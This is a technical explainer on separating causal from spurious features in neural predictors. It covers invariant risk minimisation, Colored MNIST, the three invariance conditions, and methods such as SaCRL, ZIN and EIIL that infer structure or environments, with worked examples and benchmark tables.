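# Separating causal from spurious features in neural predictors, and judging the result without ground truth

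## Causal and spurious features, and what is missing when there is no ground truth

A neural network trained to predict a label uses any feature of the input that helps. Here, a *causal feature* is one whose relation to the label comes from the mechanism of interest and holds when the context changes. For example, an animal's outline identifies the animal in any photograph. A *spurious feature* also predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label can change elsewhere, as when it results only from how somebody gathered the data.

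Several families of methods try to keep the causal features and drop the spurious ones. Invariant risk minimisation trains on several datasets at once and looks for a rule that is best in all of them. Other methods divide a network's internal features between separate output layers, and causal representation learning tries to recover the hidden variables that generated the data. In most applications nobody has labelled which features are causal, so it is hard to tell whether any of these methods has worked.

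### Why ordinary training absorbs context

A predictor consists of two functions. The *representation*, Φ, turns the raw input x into a set of internal features, and the *classifier*, w, turns those features into a prediction, so the whole predictor is w(Φ(x)). In a deep network, Φ usually includes nearly all the layers, and w is a small output layer, or *head*. Ordinary training adjusts both to minimise the average error on the pooled training examples. This is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), where "risk" means expected error. The objective does not depend on why a feature predicts the label.

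*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the consequence with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of camels show desert. A network can therefore reach a low training error with the rule "green means cow, beige means camel", but then fail on a cow on a sandy beach. The rule is good by ERM's standard because grass did predict cows in the training set.

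*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that a commercial image tagger recognised a cow in an alpine pasture with 0.99 confidence but missed one on a beach. The paper also tested a classifier on images from camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife from a fixed spot. The classifier got 19% of animal images wrong at locations it had trained on and 41% wrong at new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and just under 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. Scenery is therefore probably only part of the cause, since lighting and camera type also change from place to place.

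One way out is to use information about where the data came from. An *environment* (many papers say *domain*) is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital, one year or one camera. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another do. The gap is small, but it shows that the link between cows and grass varies by country, while the shape of a cow stays the same. Pooling and shuffling the pictures destroys that information. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling is standard practice. For example, the people who prepared MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, deliberately mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be similar.

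### Structural equations and interventions

To say which changes of environment a predictor should survive, researchers borrow from the theory of causation. A *structural equation model* writes each variable as a function of its direct causes plus random noise. An *intervention* replaces one or more of those equations and leaves the others alone. Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example with a label Y and two inputs:

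- X₁ is noise with variance σ²
- Y is X₁ plus fresh noise with variance σ²
- X₂ is Y plus fresh noise with variance 1

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) describes the relevant distinction as one between seeing and doing. Seeing a high X₂ is good evidence of a high Y, but forcing X₂ to a high value does not change Y.

Let σ² be 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best linear prediction of Y from both inputs gives X₂ a weight of 10/11 in the first and 20/21 in the second, leaving almost nothing for X₁. X₂ gets most of the weight because it tracks Y more closely than Y's own cause does. But these weights change with the environment, while the best weight for a prediction from X₁ alone is exactly 1 in both. If someone intervenes and sets X₂ to a million, the rule fitted to both inputs is wrong by roughly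 900,000, while predictions from X₁ alone don't change. Each such intervention creates a new environment. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any intervention that leaves the expected value of Y given its direct causes unchanged and keeps the noise in Y within a finite range.

### Common causes, effects of the label, and selection

Machine-learning papers often use "confounding" for any spurious correlation, but the word has a narrower meaning. Two other situations also called confounding work differently.

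A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate though neither causes the other. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, give a medical example. They pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. The hospital system was a confounder because it affected both how likely a patient was to have pneumonia and how the image looked. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing. Networks identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of images, so they could use it to predict pneumonia. The team then built artificial cohorts that differed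 only in how pneumonia cases were distributed between the two sites. A roughly tenfold gap in prevalence improved the score on new images from the same hospitals, but not on images from a third system in Indiana.

In other cases the spurious feature is an *effect of the label*. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain, so a drain in the image follows from the diagnosis. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that a network scored an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains but 0.770 on images without them. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, the ones such a tool is meant to catch. The gap was smaller in the model that Pedersen and colleagues examined, which scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

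*Selection* creates a correlation by determining which cases enter the dataset. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, imagine a training set restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict rating in the training set even if it does not among all films. Arjovsky and colleagues also attribute the correlation in the cows and camels example to selection, because it comes from which pictures people took.

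The same correlation could have any of these origins, and the remedy depends on which one it has. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved that no single rule of statistical independence is right for all of them. They also showed that, in general, the origin cannot be determined from the data, so a person has to supply it. They don't see this as much of a problem, because people usually know how they collected their data. Their own examples suggest that the origin can still be disputed. They class geographic region, in a satellite-image dataset, as a common cause, because some regions were easier to collect from and so appear too often. Many readers would call that selection. Kaur and colleagues reply that nobody chose the regions by looking at the label, which is a fair answer but requires some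 knowledge of the project.

### What "causal" means for a picture

The term "causal feature" is imprecise when the input is an image. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) distinguishes causal learning, which predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal learning, which predicts a cause from its effects. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) adds that classifiers more often do anticausal learning. In a photograph of a cow, for example, the cow causes the cow-shaped patch of pixels, not the reverse, so the animal's outline is strictly an effect of what the label names.

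"Invariant Risk Minimization" (Arjovsky et al.) ends with an invented dialogue in which two students discuss whether an image causes its label. One reports the view that recognizing handwritten digits is an anticausal problem, because the writer chose a number before drawing it. The other answers that an annotator looked at the image and then wrote down the label, so the pixels cause the label. Both are right, because the first is talking about the number the writer intended and the second about the number the annotator recorded. Similarly, if the label for an X-ray comes from a biopsy, the disease caused both the image and the label, but if it comes from a radiologist's report on that X-ray, the image caused the label.

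In this literature, a causal feature may be either a cause or an effect of the label, provided that their relation belongs to the mechanism of interest and stays the same across contexts. Deciding which mechanism is of interest takes human judgement, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge when they informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something an analyst thinks should not matter. Using a film's genre to predict its rating may be reasonable in one application and a mistake in another. A chest drain is useless for finding untreated patients but might help someone count past cases in an archive.

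### Colored MNIST, where the answer is known

To remove that ambiguity, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, the standard test case in this field, from handwritten digits.

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. The digit and the final label therefore agree 75% of the time.
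3. Draw a colour from the *final* label, red for 1 and green for 0, flipping it with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 at test.

The order of the steps determines the causal structure. The digit helps cause the label, and the label causes the colour, although people often describe this dataset as an example of confounding. The equations above have the same structure, with X₁ causing Y and Y causing X₂.

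Consider two simple rules. One looks only at colour and guesses 1 for red and 0 for green. The other looks only at the digit and guesses 1 for 5 and above. Their expected accuracies follow directly from the flipping probabilities, with the two training environments equal in size:

| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Pooled training data | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
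| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Digit only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

ERM trains on the pooled data, where colour predicts the label ten percentage points more accurately than the digit does. Colour is right and the digit wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21% of the pooled data, and the reverse holds in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11%. The most accurate policy is therefore to follow colour whenever the two disagree. Knowing the digit changes only how confident the prediction should be. The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM fell well below chance in the test environment.

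Without the 25% label noise, the digit would predict the label perfectly, and low training error would no longer favour colour. With the noise, Colored MNIST is a deliberately hard case, in which colour, the spurious feature, predicts the label better than the digit does in every training environment, but its correlation with the label reverses at test time.

### When nobody built the data

Anyone can check whether a model trained on Colored MNIST relies on spurious features, because the process that generated the data is public. The equivalent process for a hospital's X-rays is unknown, so accuracy at a new hospital is only indirect evidence: it may be high because the model uses features of the lungs, or because the new hospital happens to share the old one's spurious correlations. In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to tests of causal representation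 learning on real data. Without annotated causal variables, a better score could come from causal factors or from correlations that happen to help with the task.

A bad score is only slightly more informative. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from outside hospitals, and that performance also dropped sharply when the training and test datasets were swapped. These drops strongly suggest that the models used spurious features, but the drops alone do not identify them. Zech and colleagues' jointly trained network fell from an AUC of 0.931 on its own hospitals to 0.815 in Indiana, and their main stated limitation was that they could not fully assess what else was contributing.

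"Ground truth" can mean three separate pieces of knowledge, and a project may have some and lack others.

Ground truth about the variables means knowing which quantities underlie the pixels and what value each takes in each example. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) distinguishes causal discovery, which assumes that the variables are observed and looks for the structure that links them, from causal representation learning, which must first find the variables. A simulator such as CausalVerse supplies them by design, but few real systems do. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used an optical experiment whose causal factors are known because they are the controls of the apparatus.

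Even when every variable is recorded, it may be unclear which causes which. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda and Baidya (2026) tracked 71 types of corporate action and 11 financial-statement items for 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters. Their reference was an expert's causal graph covering 651 pairs of an action and a financial item. Controlling for the causes the expert had listed did not separate direct links from indirect ones as expected. They trace much of the difficulty to the data, in which many actions are too rare for their effects to show. But an expert's graph is also an opinion, so a mismatch with it is harder to interpret than a mismatch with a simulator's code.

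Ground truth about which features the label depends on can be missing even when the features themselves are easy to measure. For example, chatbot developers train *reward models*, networks that score answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers. It is easy to count the words in an answer, but harder to tell whether raters liked the longer one for its length or because careful answers tend to be long. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes the general difficulty: the options differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which factors drove the choice. *What's In My Human Feedback?* likewise starts from the observation that practitioners lack a clear understanding of what their feedback data encodes.

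*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) works without ground truth by assuming that true quality depends only on a few causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, which a language model is asked to name. Everything else is treated as spurious and left unspecified. The resulting reward model gained up to 5.4% in average accuracy on a standard benchmark. This is a good reason to use the method, but weak evidence that the list of attributes is correct, because there is no independent list to compare it with.

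Medical imaging is often an intermediate case, with one spurious feature known and the rest unknown. Chest drains are a well-known spurious feature, so researchers can check for them, but the drain labels can be unreliable. The large X-ray collection CheXpert has no drain labels, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a second network to detect drains. That network reached an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and the paper kept only the X-rays on which the network's output was most extreme. Pedersen and colleagues inspected by eye five images from another collection, whose drain labels also came partly from a network, and found a drain in three that were labeled "no drain". Five images is a very small sample, but it shows that the drain labels need checking too.

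The ideal test would compare a patient's X-ray with the one the same patient would have had with the same lungs and no tube. Veitch and colleagues point out that nobody observes this counterfactual, so a direct check is impossible. They instead offer statistical conditions that a model must satisfy on ordinary data if removing the tube would not change its predictions. These conditions depend on the causal structure behind the data.

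## Deciding which kind of stability to demand

Methods that compare environments look for an "invariant" representation, but the word has at least three meanings, which usually conflict. Let E be the environment an example comes from. A method can demand any of these conditions on the representation Φ and the label Y:

- *Conditional invariance*: Φ is independent of E given Y. Among examples with the same label, the representation has the same distribution in every environment.
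- *Sufficiency*: Y is independent of E given Φ. Among examples with the same representation, each label is equally likely in every environment.
- *Marginal invariance*: Φ is independent of E. The representation has the same distribution in every environment, whatever the labels.

Kaur and colleagues sort well-known methods this way. IRM is designed for sufficiency. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) trains features to keep a second network from telling the environments apart, so it targets marginal invariance. Its variant CDANN does the same within each label, so it targets conditional invariance.

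### Two hospitals and one symptom

Suppose a disease causes a symptom and affects 10% of patients at hospital A and 30% at hospital B. At both hospitals, a test for the symptom is positive for 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it.

At A, 90 of 100 sick patients and 90 of 900 healthy ones test positive. At B, 270 of 300 sick patients and 70 of 700 healthy ones test positive.

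| Quantity | Hospital A | Hospital B | Condition it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom among the sick | 90% | 90% | Conditional invariance: holds |
| Symptom among the healthy | 10% | 10% | Conditional invariance: holds |
| Symptom among all patients | 18% | 34% | Marginal invariance: fails |
| Disease among patients with the symptom | 50% | 79% | Sufficiency: fails |

The symptom's rate among sick patients and its rate among healthy patients are each the same at both hospitals, and only the prevalence of the disease differs. A method that demanded marginal invariance would still reject the symptom because it is more common at B, and one that demanded sufficiency would reject it because a patient who has it is more likely to be sick there. Sufficiency would even rule out a predictor that ignores the symptom, since the overall share of sick patients differs between the hospitals.

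Reweighting the patients so that half are sick at each hospital makes all three conditions hold. The symptom then appears in 50% of patients at both hospitals, and 90% of patients with the symptom are sick.

A cause of the disease shows a different pattern. Suppose smokers have a 15% risk and non-smokers 5% everywhere, but 20% of patients smoke at A and 50% at B. Smoking satisfies sufficiency because the risk given smoking status is the same at both. It fails marginal invariance because the smoking rates differ, and conditional invariance because smokers make up 43% of the sick at A and 75% at B.

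### How the causal structure selects the condition

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, generalise this reasoning. They assume that a hidden factor, such as room lighting, affects the input but does not cause the label. The factor and the label share a hidden common cause, and only the distribution of that cause changes between environments. They prove that such data must have one of three causal structures. The part of the input that the factor does not affect satisfies a different condition in each structure.

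In their example of an anti-causal problem, where the label causes the input, a network screened for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Both the disease and the lighting affect the photograph, and staff at some clinics might leave the lights on for patients who see badly. Damaged blood vessels are equally common among sick patients at every clinic, so the right condition is conditional invariance.

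In a *confounded-descendant* problem, the input mixes causes and effects of the label, as a large set of medical tests might. The causes satisfy sufficiency. In a *confounded-outcome* problem, the stable part of the input and the hidden common cause both help cause the label. For example, whether readers mark a review as helpful depends on both its text and how upbeat those readers are. The right condition here is marginal invariance.

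The benefit also depends on the causal structure. In the confounded-descendant case, one predictor is optimal in every environment. In the anti-causal case, error can rise only in proportion to the change in label frequencies. In the confounded-outcome case, there is no guarantee without further assumptions, because the relation between the stable features and the label may change.

IRM requires slightly less than sufficiency, only that one classifier be optimal in every environment. It usually has no solution on anti-causal data when label prevalence varies between environments. Wang and Veitch point out that people who use IRM routinely rebalance the labels first, often without documenting it. They regard this as a change in the assumed causal structure, not a harmless training trick. IRM failed when they let prevalence differ between environments in a simplified Colored MNIST.

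### Counterfactual invariance

These conditions describe whole distributions, but we usually want the prediction for an individual case to stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* to an attribute Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two values z and z′, where X(z) is the input that would have occurred if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same.

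Z is an attribute, such as a review's sentiment, rather than an environment, and the theory needs data from only one environment. In an anti-causal problem, where the label causes the input, counterfactual invariance implies that predictions are independent of Z given the label. When the input causes the label, the condition depends on what links the label to Z. If a confounder links them, predictions must be independent of Z overall. If selection links them and the association is purely spurious, predictions must be independent of Z given the label.

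Each condition gives a penalty, or *regulariser*, to add to the training objective. The marginal penalty measures the distance between the distributions of predictions for different values of Z. The conditional penalty measures the same distance separately within each label.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on Amazon clothing reviews, using the language model BERT to predict the star rating. They altered the words "the" and "a" to carry information about an artificial Z. The problem is anti-causal because reviewers write the text to explain their rating. Switching the altered words changed 1.4% of predicted labels under the conditional penalty and 2.8% under the best marginal one. In another anti-causal task, with sentiment as Z, the marginal penalty, which is the wrong one for such tasks, made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

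Even the right penalty does not guarantee counterfactual invariance, because individual predictions can change in ways that cancel out and leave the distributions equal. Veitch and colleagues consider this gap a fundamental limit of observational data.

### Letting the data choose

All this requires someone to supply the causal structure, and Kaur and colleagues showed that data alone cannot generally reveal it. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to avoid this requirement by allowing only Wang and Veitch's three structures and adding assumptions about the environments. Their method, SaCRL, measures how far a representation is from meeting each condition and mainly enforces the closest one.

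The *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) measures the dependence between two variables. To test marginal invariance, we make two tables that record, for every pair of examples, how similar their representations are and whether they share an environment. We then centre both tables, multiply them entry by entry and average the result to get HSIC. The average is positive if examples from the same environment tend to have similar representations. With a suitable similarity function and unlimited data, HSIC is zero exactly when representation and environment are independent.

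The other two conditions need an extra step. For conditional invariance, SaCRL predicts the representation and the environment from the label, subtracts the predictions, and applies HSIC to the remainders. It does the same for sufficiency, but predicts the label and the environment from the representation. Behnam and Wang prove that this works if the remainders are independent of the variable used for the prediction.

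That assumption fails in the hospital example. If the symptom is coded as 1 or 0, its remainder is 0.1 or −0.9 for a sick patient and 0.9 or −0.1 for a healthy one, so we can tell from it who is sick. If each hospital has the same number of patients, we can also tell this from the hospital's remainder. The two remainders are therefore dependent, and HSIC is above zero even though conditional invariance holds exactly.

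SaCRL turns the three violations V₁, V₂ and V₃ into weights proportional to exp(−βVₖ). If the violations are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.12, the smallest gets 35% of the weight with β = 1 and 98% with β = 50. Training starts with a low β and raises it, so the choice among the three starts soft and hardens. The objective adds the penalty from the weighted violations to the prediction error in the worst environments. In simulations, the gradual choice found the intended structure in 89.0% of runs, compared with 79.5% when the choice was hard throughout.

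The environments must also differ in the distribution of the inputs, of the inputs given the label, and of the label given the inputs. Without the relevant variation, a condition cannot be tested. In one simulation, SaCRL found the intended structure in 71.5% of runs with two environments and 89.0% with three.

### Can only the true structure's condition be met?

The method depends on Behnam and Wang's claim that a representation can meet the true structure's condition and still predict well, but must discard useful information to meet either of the others. The hospital example fits this claim because the symptom is useful and meets only conditional invariance.

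Their proof does not fully establish the claim. It shows that the stable part of the input meets its own condition and fails the other two. For all other predictive representations, they define η as the smallest violation of a wrong condition that any such representation can achieve, and state that η is above zero if the data are *faithful*, meaning that they contain no independences beyond those the causal graph implies. But faithfulness concerns the variables in the graph, not every function a network could compute from them, so the crucial step, that η is above zero, is close to an assumption.

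The claim is false when each label has the same frequency in every environment. If Φ is independent of E given Y, and Y is independent of E, then Φ and Y together are independent of E, so all three conditions hold. This happened when the hospitals were reweighted.

It also affects the main test. In simulated data, SaCRL found the intended structure in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 samples. But in the anti-causal simulation, the label is a fair coin flip in every environment and only the noise varies. Any representation that meets conditional invariance there also meets the other two conditions, so the claimed asymmetry cannot explain the success. In the confounded-outcome simulation, the spread of the stable features differs between environments while their relation to the label does not, so they satisfy sufficiency but not marginal invariance, which Behnam and Wang count as the right answer.

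Behnam and Wang's tests on three published causal networks are better evidence, because other researchers had drawn the graphs. SaCRL chose the right structure in 75% to 95% of runs across five tasks, while always giving the same answer would be right on at most three of the five. However, none of the tasks was anti-causal, and they kept only tasks in which the competing condition was clearly violated.

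Choosing between conditional and marginal invariance is even harder when the representation is weak. A representation that is the same for every input meets both trivially, and SaCRL relies on prediction error to exclude it. One that is only slightly predictive can also come close to meeting both. If the test were positive for 55% of sick patients and 45% of healthy ones, it would be positive for 46% of patients at A and 48% at B. Conditional invariance would hold exactly, and marginal invariance would nearly hold.

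### Results on image benchmarks

Behnam and Wang also tested SaCRL on Colored MNIST and three collections of ordinary images. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven categories; VLCS combines four photograph collections; and OfficeHome shows 65 categories in four styles. For each of these collections, they trained on three domains, tested on the fourth, and averaged the results over the four choices of test domain.

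| Test accuracy | ERM | IRM | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 27.2% | 21.3% | 45.2% |
| PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| OfficeHome | 56.5% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

On Colored MNIST, SaCRL beat the other methods but was less accurate than a coin flip, and far below the 75% accuracy possible from the digit alone. It selected the anti-causal structure in 92% of runs, but this is weak evidence that it had found the structure, because labels are equally common in both training environments, so the digit meets all three conditions. CIRCE always enforces conditional invariance, the condition for the anti-causal structure, and scored only 10.3%, about what colour alone would give. SaCRL's advantage over CIRCE therefore cannot come from picking a better condition.

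Colored MNIST is also a counterexample to the idea that imposing the right condition doesn't reduce predictive power. Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments, so a model has to give up training accuracy to become stable. CACM, a method by Kaur and colleagues, reached 70.4%, but they had specified that colour was the spurious attribute and that the label caused the colour.

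The gains on the other three benchmarks are more encouraging but are not direct evidence that SaCRL identified a causal structure. Behnam and Wang chose the penalty strength by accuracy on the test domain and kept the main image network frozen. When they trained the whole network and tested on PACS photographs, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

### When none of the three structures is right

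On PACS, SaCRL chose the confounded-descendant structure when photographs or cartoons were held out, and the anti-causal structure when paintings or sketches were held out. Behnam and Wang take this as a sign that the method responds to the data, but any two of these training sets share two of their three domains, and it is hard to see why leaving out cartoons would change whether a dog causes its picture. Their statistical test rejected all three conditions on every split, so they describe each choice only as the closest available structure.

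SaCRL was also tested on simulated data in which the input and the label influence each other, so none of the three structures is true. When the influence was equal in both directions, SaCRL gave the anti-causal and confounded-descendant structures about 42% of the weight each. It reached 73.9% accuracy, against 61.2% for ERM, so a mixture of penalties can help even when no structure fits.

The statistical test was less reliable here. It correctly detected a mismatch when one direction was somewhat stronger, with p-values between 0.011 and 0.033. When both directions had equal influence, the average p-value was 0.181, which would not normally count as a warning. The nearly equal weights were a better warning. In simulations with a known structure, SaCRL was right in only 41.7% of runs when its top two weights differed by less than 0.1, compared with 95.0% when they differed by more than 0.5.

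## Finding environments that differ enough

All the conditions in the previous section compare environments, so applying them requires first dividing the data into environments. In a useful division, the relation between the spurious features and the label varies across environments, while the causal relation stays the same.

### Where environments come from

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) allows environments to come from ordinary observations, interventions on a known variable, interventions with an unknown target, and observations made after conditions changed. In one example from gene-knockout experiments, a gene's activity varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for a second gene's activity. The second gene is therefore a candidate cause of the first.

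Data can also be split into environments by annotator. Two radiologists who see different patients can serve as two environments if they apply the same standard. If only one of them labels a faint shadow as pneumonia, the relation between the lungs and the label changes too, and the causal feature looks unstable.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) point out in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that even when the data's source device, hospital and department are all recorded, it may be unclear which of them should define the environments.

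### Random splits and splits on an effect of the label

If we shuffle a dataset and cut it in half, both halves come from the same distribution. With enough data, every feature relates to the label in the same way in both, so IRM rejects no features and gives the same result as ERM.

Peters and colleagues' method fails more safely. For every set of variables, it tests whether one regression fits all environments, and it names as causes only the variables that appear in every set that passes. When the environments are identical, the empty set passes too, so the method names no causes. Merging two environments gives each test more data, but Peters and colleagues show that it can shrink but never enlarge the set of identifiable causes.

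A single dataset can still be split into environments using a variable that the label does not affect, such as one recorded before the label was determined. Given all the direct causes of the label, such a variable carries no further information about it, so the relation between the label and those causes is the same in every environment.

Splitting on an effect of the label has no such guarantee. Suppose we pool the two training environments of Colored MNIST and then split the images by colour, which the label causes. Among images of the digits 5 to 9, 94% of the red ones have label 1, but only 35% of the green ones do. The digit's relation to the label now differs between the environments, so the digit wrongly looks spurious. Colour wrongly passes the test, because each environment contains only one colour and a single rule (an 85% chance of label 1 for red and 15% for green) is optimal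 in both.

### Two processes that produce the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that, in general, an algorithm cannot find the right way to divide the data into environments from the inputs and labels alone. Their example has two binary features, X₁ and X₂, and two equally large environments. In process A, X₁ causes the label and the label causes X₂. In process B, X₂ causes the label and the label causes X₁.

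| How often each feature matches the label | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Process A, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Process A, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Process B, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Process B, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either process, pooled | 75% | 85% |

The pooled data are also the same in every other respect. In both processes, the two features match the label together in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of cases, X₁ alone matches in 11.25%, X₂ alone in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm given only the pooled data receives the same input from both processes and must treat them alike, so it is wrong about at least one. When the environments are marked, it is easy to see that the stable feature is X₁ in process A and X₂ in process B.

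Lin and colleagues extend this to a general theorem that any data distribution generated in this way can also be produced by another process with different causal features. More data of the same kind therefore does not help identify the causal features.

Process A describes Colored MNIST, with the digit as X₁ and colour as X₂. Lin and colleagues used process B to build a second dataset, MCOLOR, in which colour is the causal feature and the digit matches the label only 10% of the time at test time. Creager and colleagues' method, EIIL, infers its own environments.

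| Test accuracy | Has the true environments | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM did well on both. A method that doesn't use environments can still succeed on a particular dataset, but its success depends on an assumption that the pooled data cannot confirm.

### Using time, place and other side information

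Lin and colleagues' remedy, ZIN, requires an extra variable Z for each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. One network takes Z as input and assigns the example to one of K environments, or partly to several. A penalty compares the loss of one shared classifier with the losses of separate classifiers fitted to each environment. If the separate classifiers do better, the representation contains something whose relation to the label varies across environments. The network that assigns environments is trained to maximize this penalty, while the representation is trained to keep both the penalty and the prediction error small.

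Two conditions must hold. Here, H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, X_v denotes the causal features, and ρ(Z) is a division based on Z.

- *Invariance preservation*: H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ. Given the causal features, no division based on Z tells us anything more about the label.
- *Distinguishing power*: for each spurious feature X_s, some ρ makes H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) smaller than H(Y | X_s) by at least a fixed amount. Some division must expose each spurious feature as unstable.

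Under further technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for ZIN to select exactly the causal features. The proofs cover selection among given features and linear representations, but not deep networks in general. The first condition rules out using the label, any effect of it, or a direct cause that is missing from the input. Checking this condition fully would require knowing the causal features, so in practice researchers have to justify it from what they know about how the data arose.

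In one simulation, a spurious feature matched the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second. ZIN used only the time of each example and reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment. IRM reached 85.5% when given the true division into environments, and ERM reached 57.3%.

The choice of Z mattered on real data. When models were trained to classify land cover from satellite measurements and tested on Africa, ZIN scored 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score with climate to the fact that climate provides direct information about land cover, which violates the first condition.

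They also trained models to detect smiling in celebrity photographs in which gender was a spurious feature. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment rose from 47.6% with one facial attribute as Z to 67.3% with seven. One of the seven was "high cheekbones", which is probably partly an effect of smiling, so violating the first condition does not always ruin the result.

### Inferring environments from a model's errors

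EIIL uses no side information and works in three steps:

1. Train a reference model with ERM and freeze it.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments so that the reference model's output relates to the label as differently as possible in each.
3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or another method that needs environments.

If the reference model uses only colour, the best division puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label correctly 100% of the time in the first environment and 0% in the second, while the digit predicts it correctly 75% of the time in both. The original environments differ much less, with colour correct 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In Creager and colleagues' own experiments on Colored MNIST, EIIL scored 68.4%, and IRM with the original environments scored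 65.5%.

EIIL implicitly assumes that the reference model relies on the spurious feature. MCOLOR has the same pooled training distribution, so ERM again relies on colour, and EIIL divides the data the same way and keeps the digit. On MCOLOR the digit is the wrong feature to keep, which explains the 17.8%.

Creager and colleagues showed the same weakness by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST. With more than 20% noise, EIIL matched or beat IRM. With less than 10%, the digit predicted the label better than colour did, so ERM learned the digit and EIIL failed. EIIL worked well at every noise level when its reference model was hand-coded to use colour.

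EIIL also helped on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. ERM did worst on waterbirds on land, which had only 56 training examples. EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, and a method given the true groups reached 84.6%. EIIL worked better with a reference model that had not finished training. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because networks learn easy background features first.

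But someone still has to decide when to stop training the reference model. In another experiment, on toxic online comments, Creager and colleagues tuned every method by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires the group labels that EIIL is meant to work without.

### Inferring environments from clusters of features

*Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* (Le, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) uses the internal features of an ERM model instead of its errors. The method groups the training images into eight clusters by their features in the network's second-to-last layer. On Colored MNIST, the clusters were 99.99% pure in colour but only 85.13% pure in label, which is about the label purity that grouping by colour alone would give.

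Within each cluster, Le and colleagues treat the examples with the less common label as "conflict" cases, in which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. The first environment contains all the conflict cases, and the second contains the same cases plus an equal number with the more common label. IRM trained on both environments reached 68.0% test accuracy, while ERM trained only on the second, balanced environment reached 65.7%. Ordinary ERM reached 16.9%, so most of the improvement came from rebalancing the data.

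Le and colleagues say their method places no requirements on the reference model, but it assumes that the clusters follow the spurious feature more closely than they follow the label. They tested this only on Colored MNIST. Lin and colleagues' argument also applies, because the method would receive the same pooled data from MCOLOR and again discard colour.

The method also needs data with some conflict cases. Le and colleagues describe a skin-cancer dataset in which almost half the benign images show a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do. A cluster of images with patches would contain only benign cases, so the method would have no minority to extract from it.

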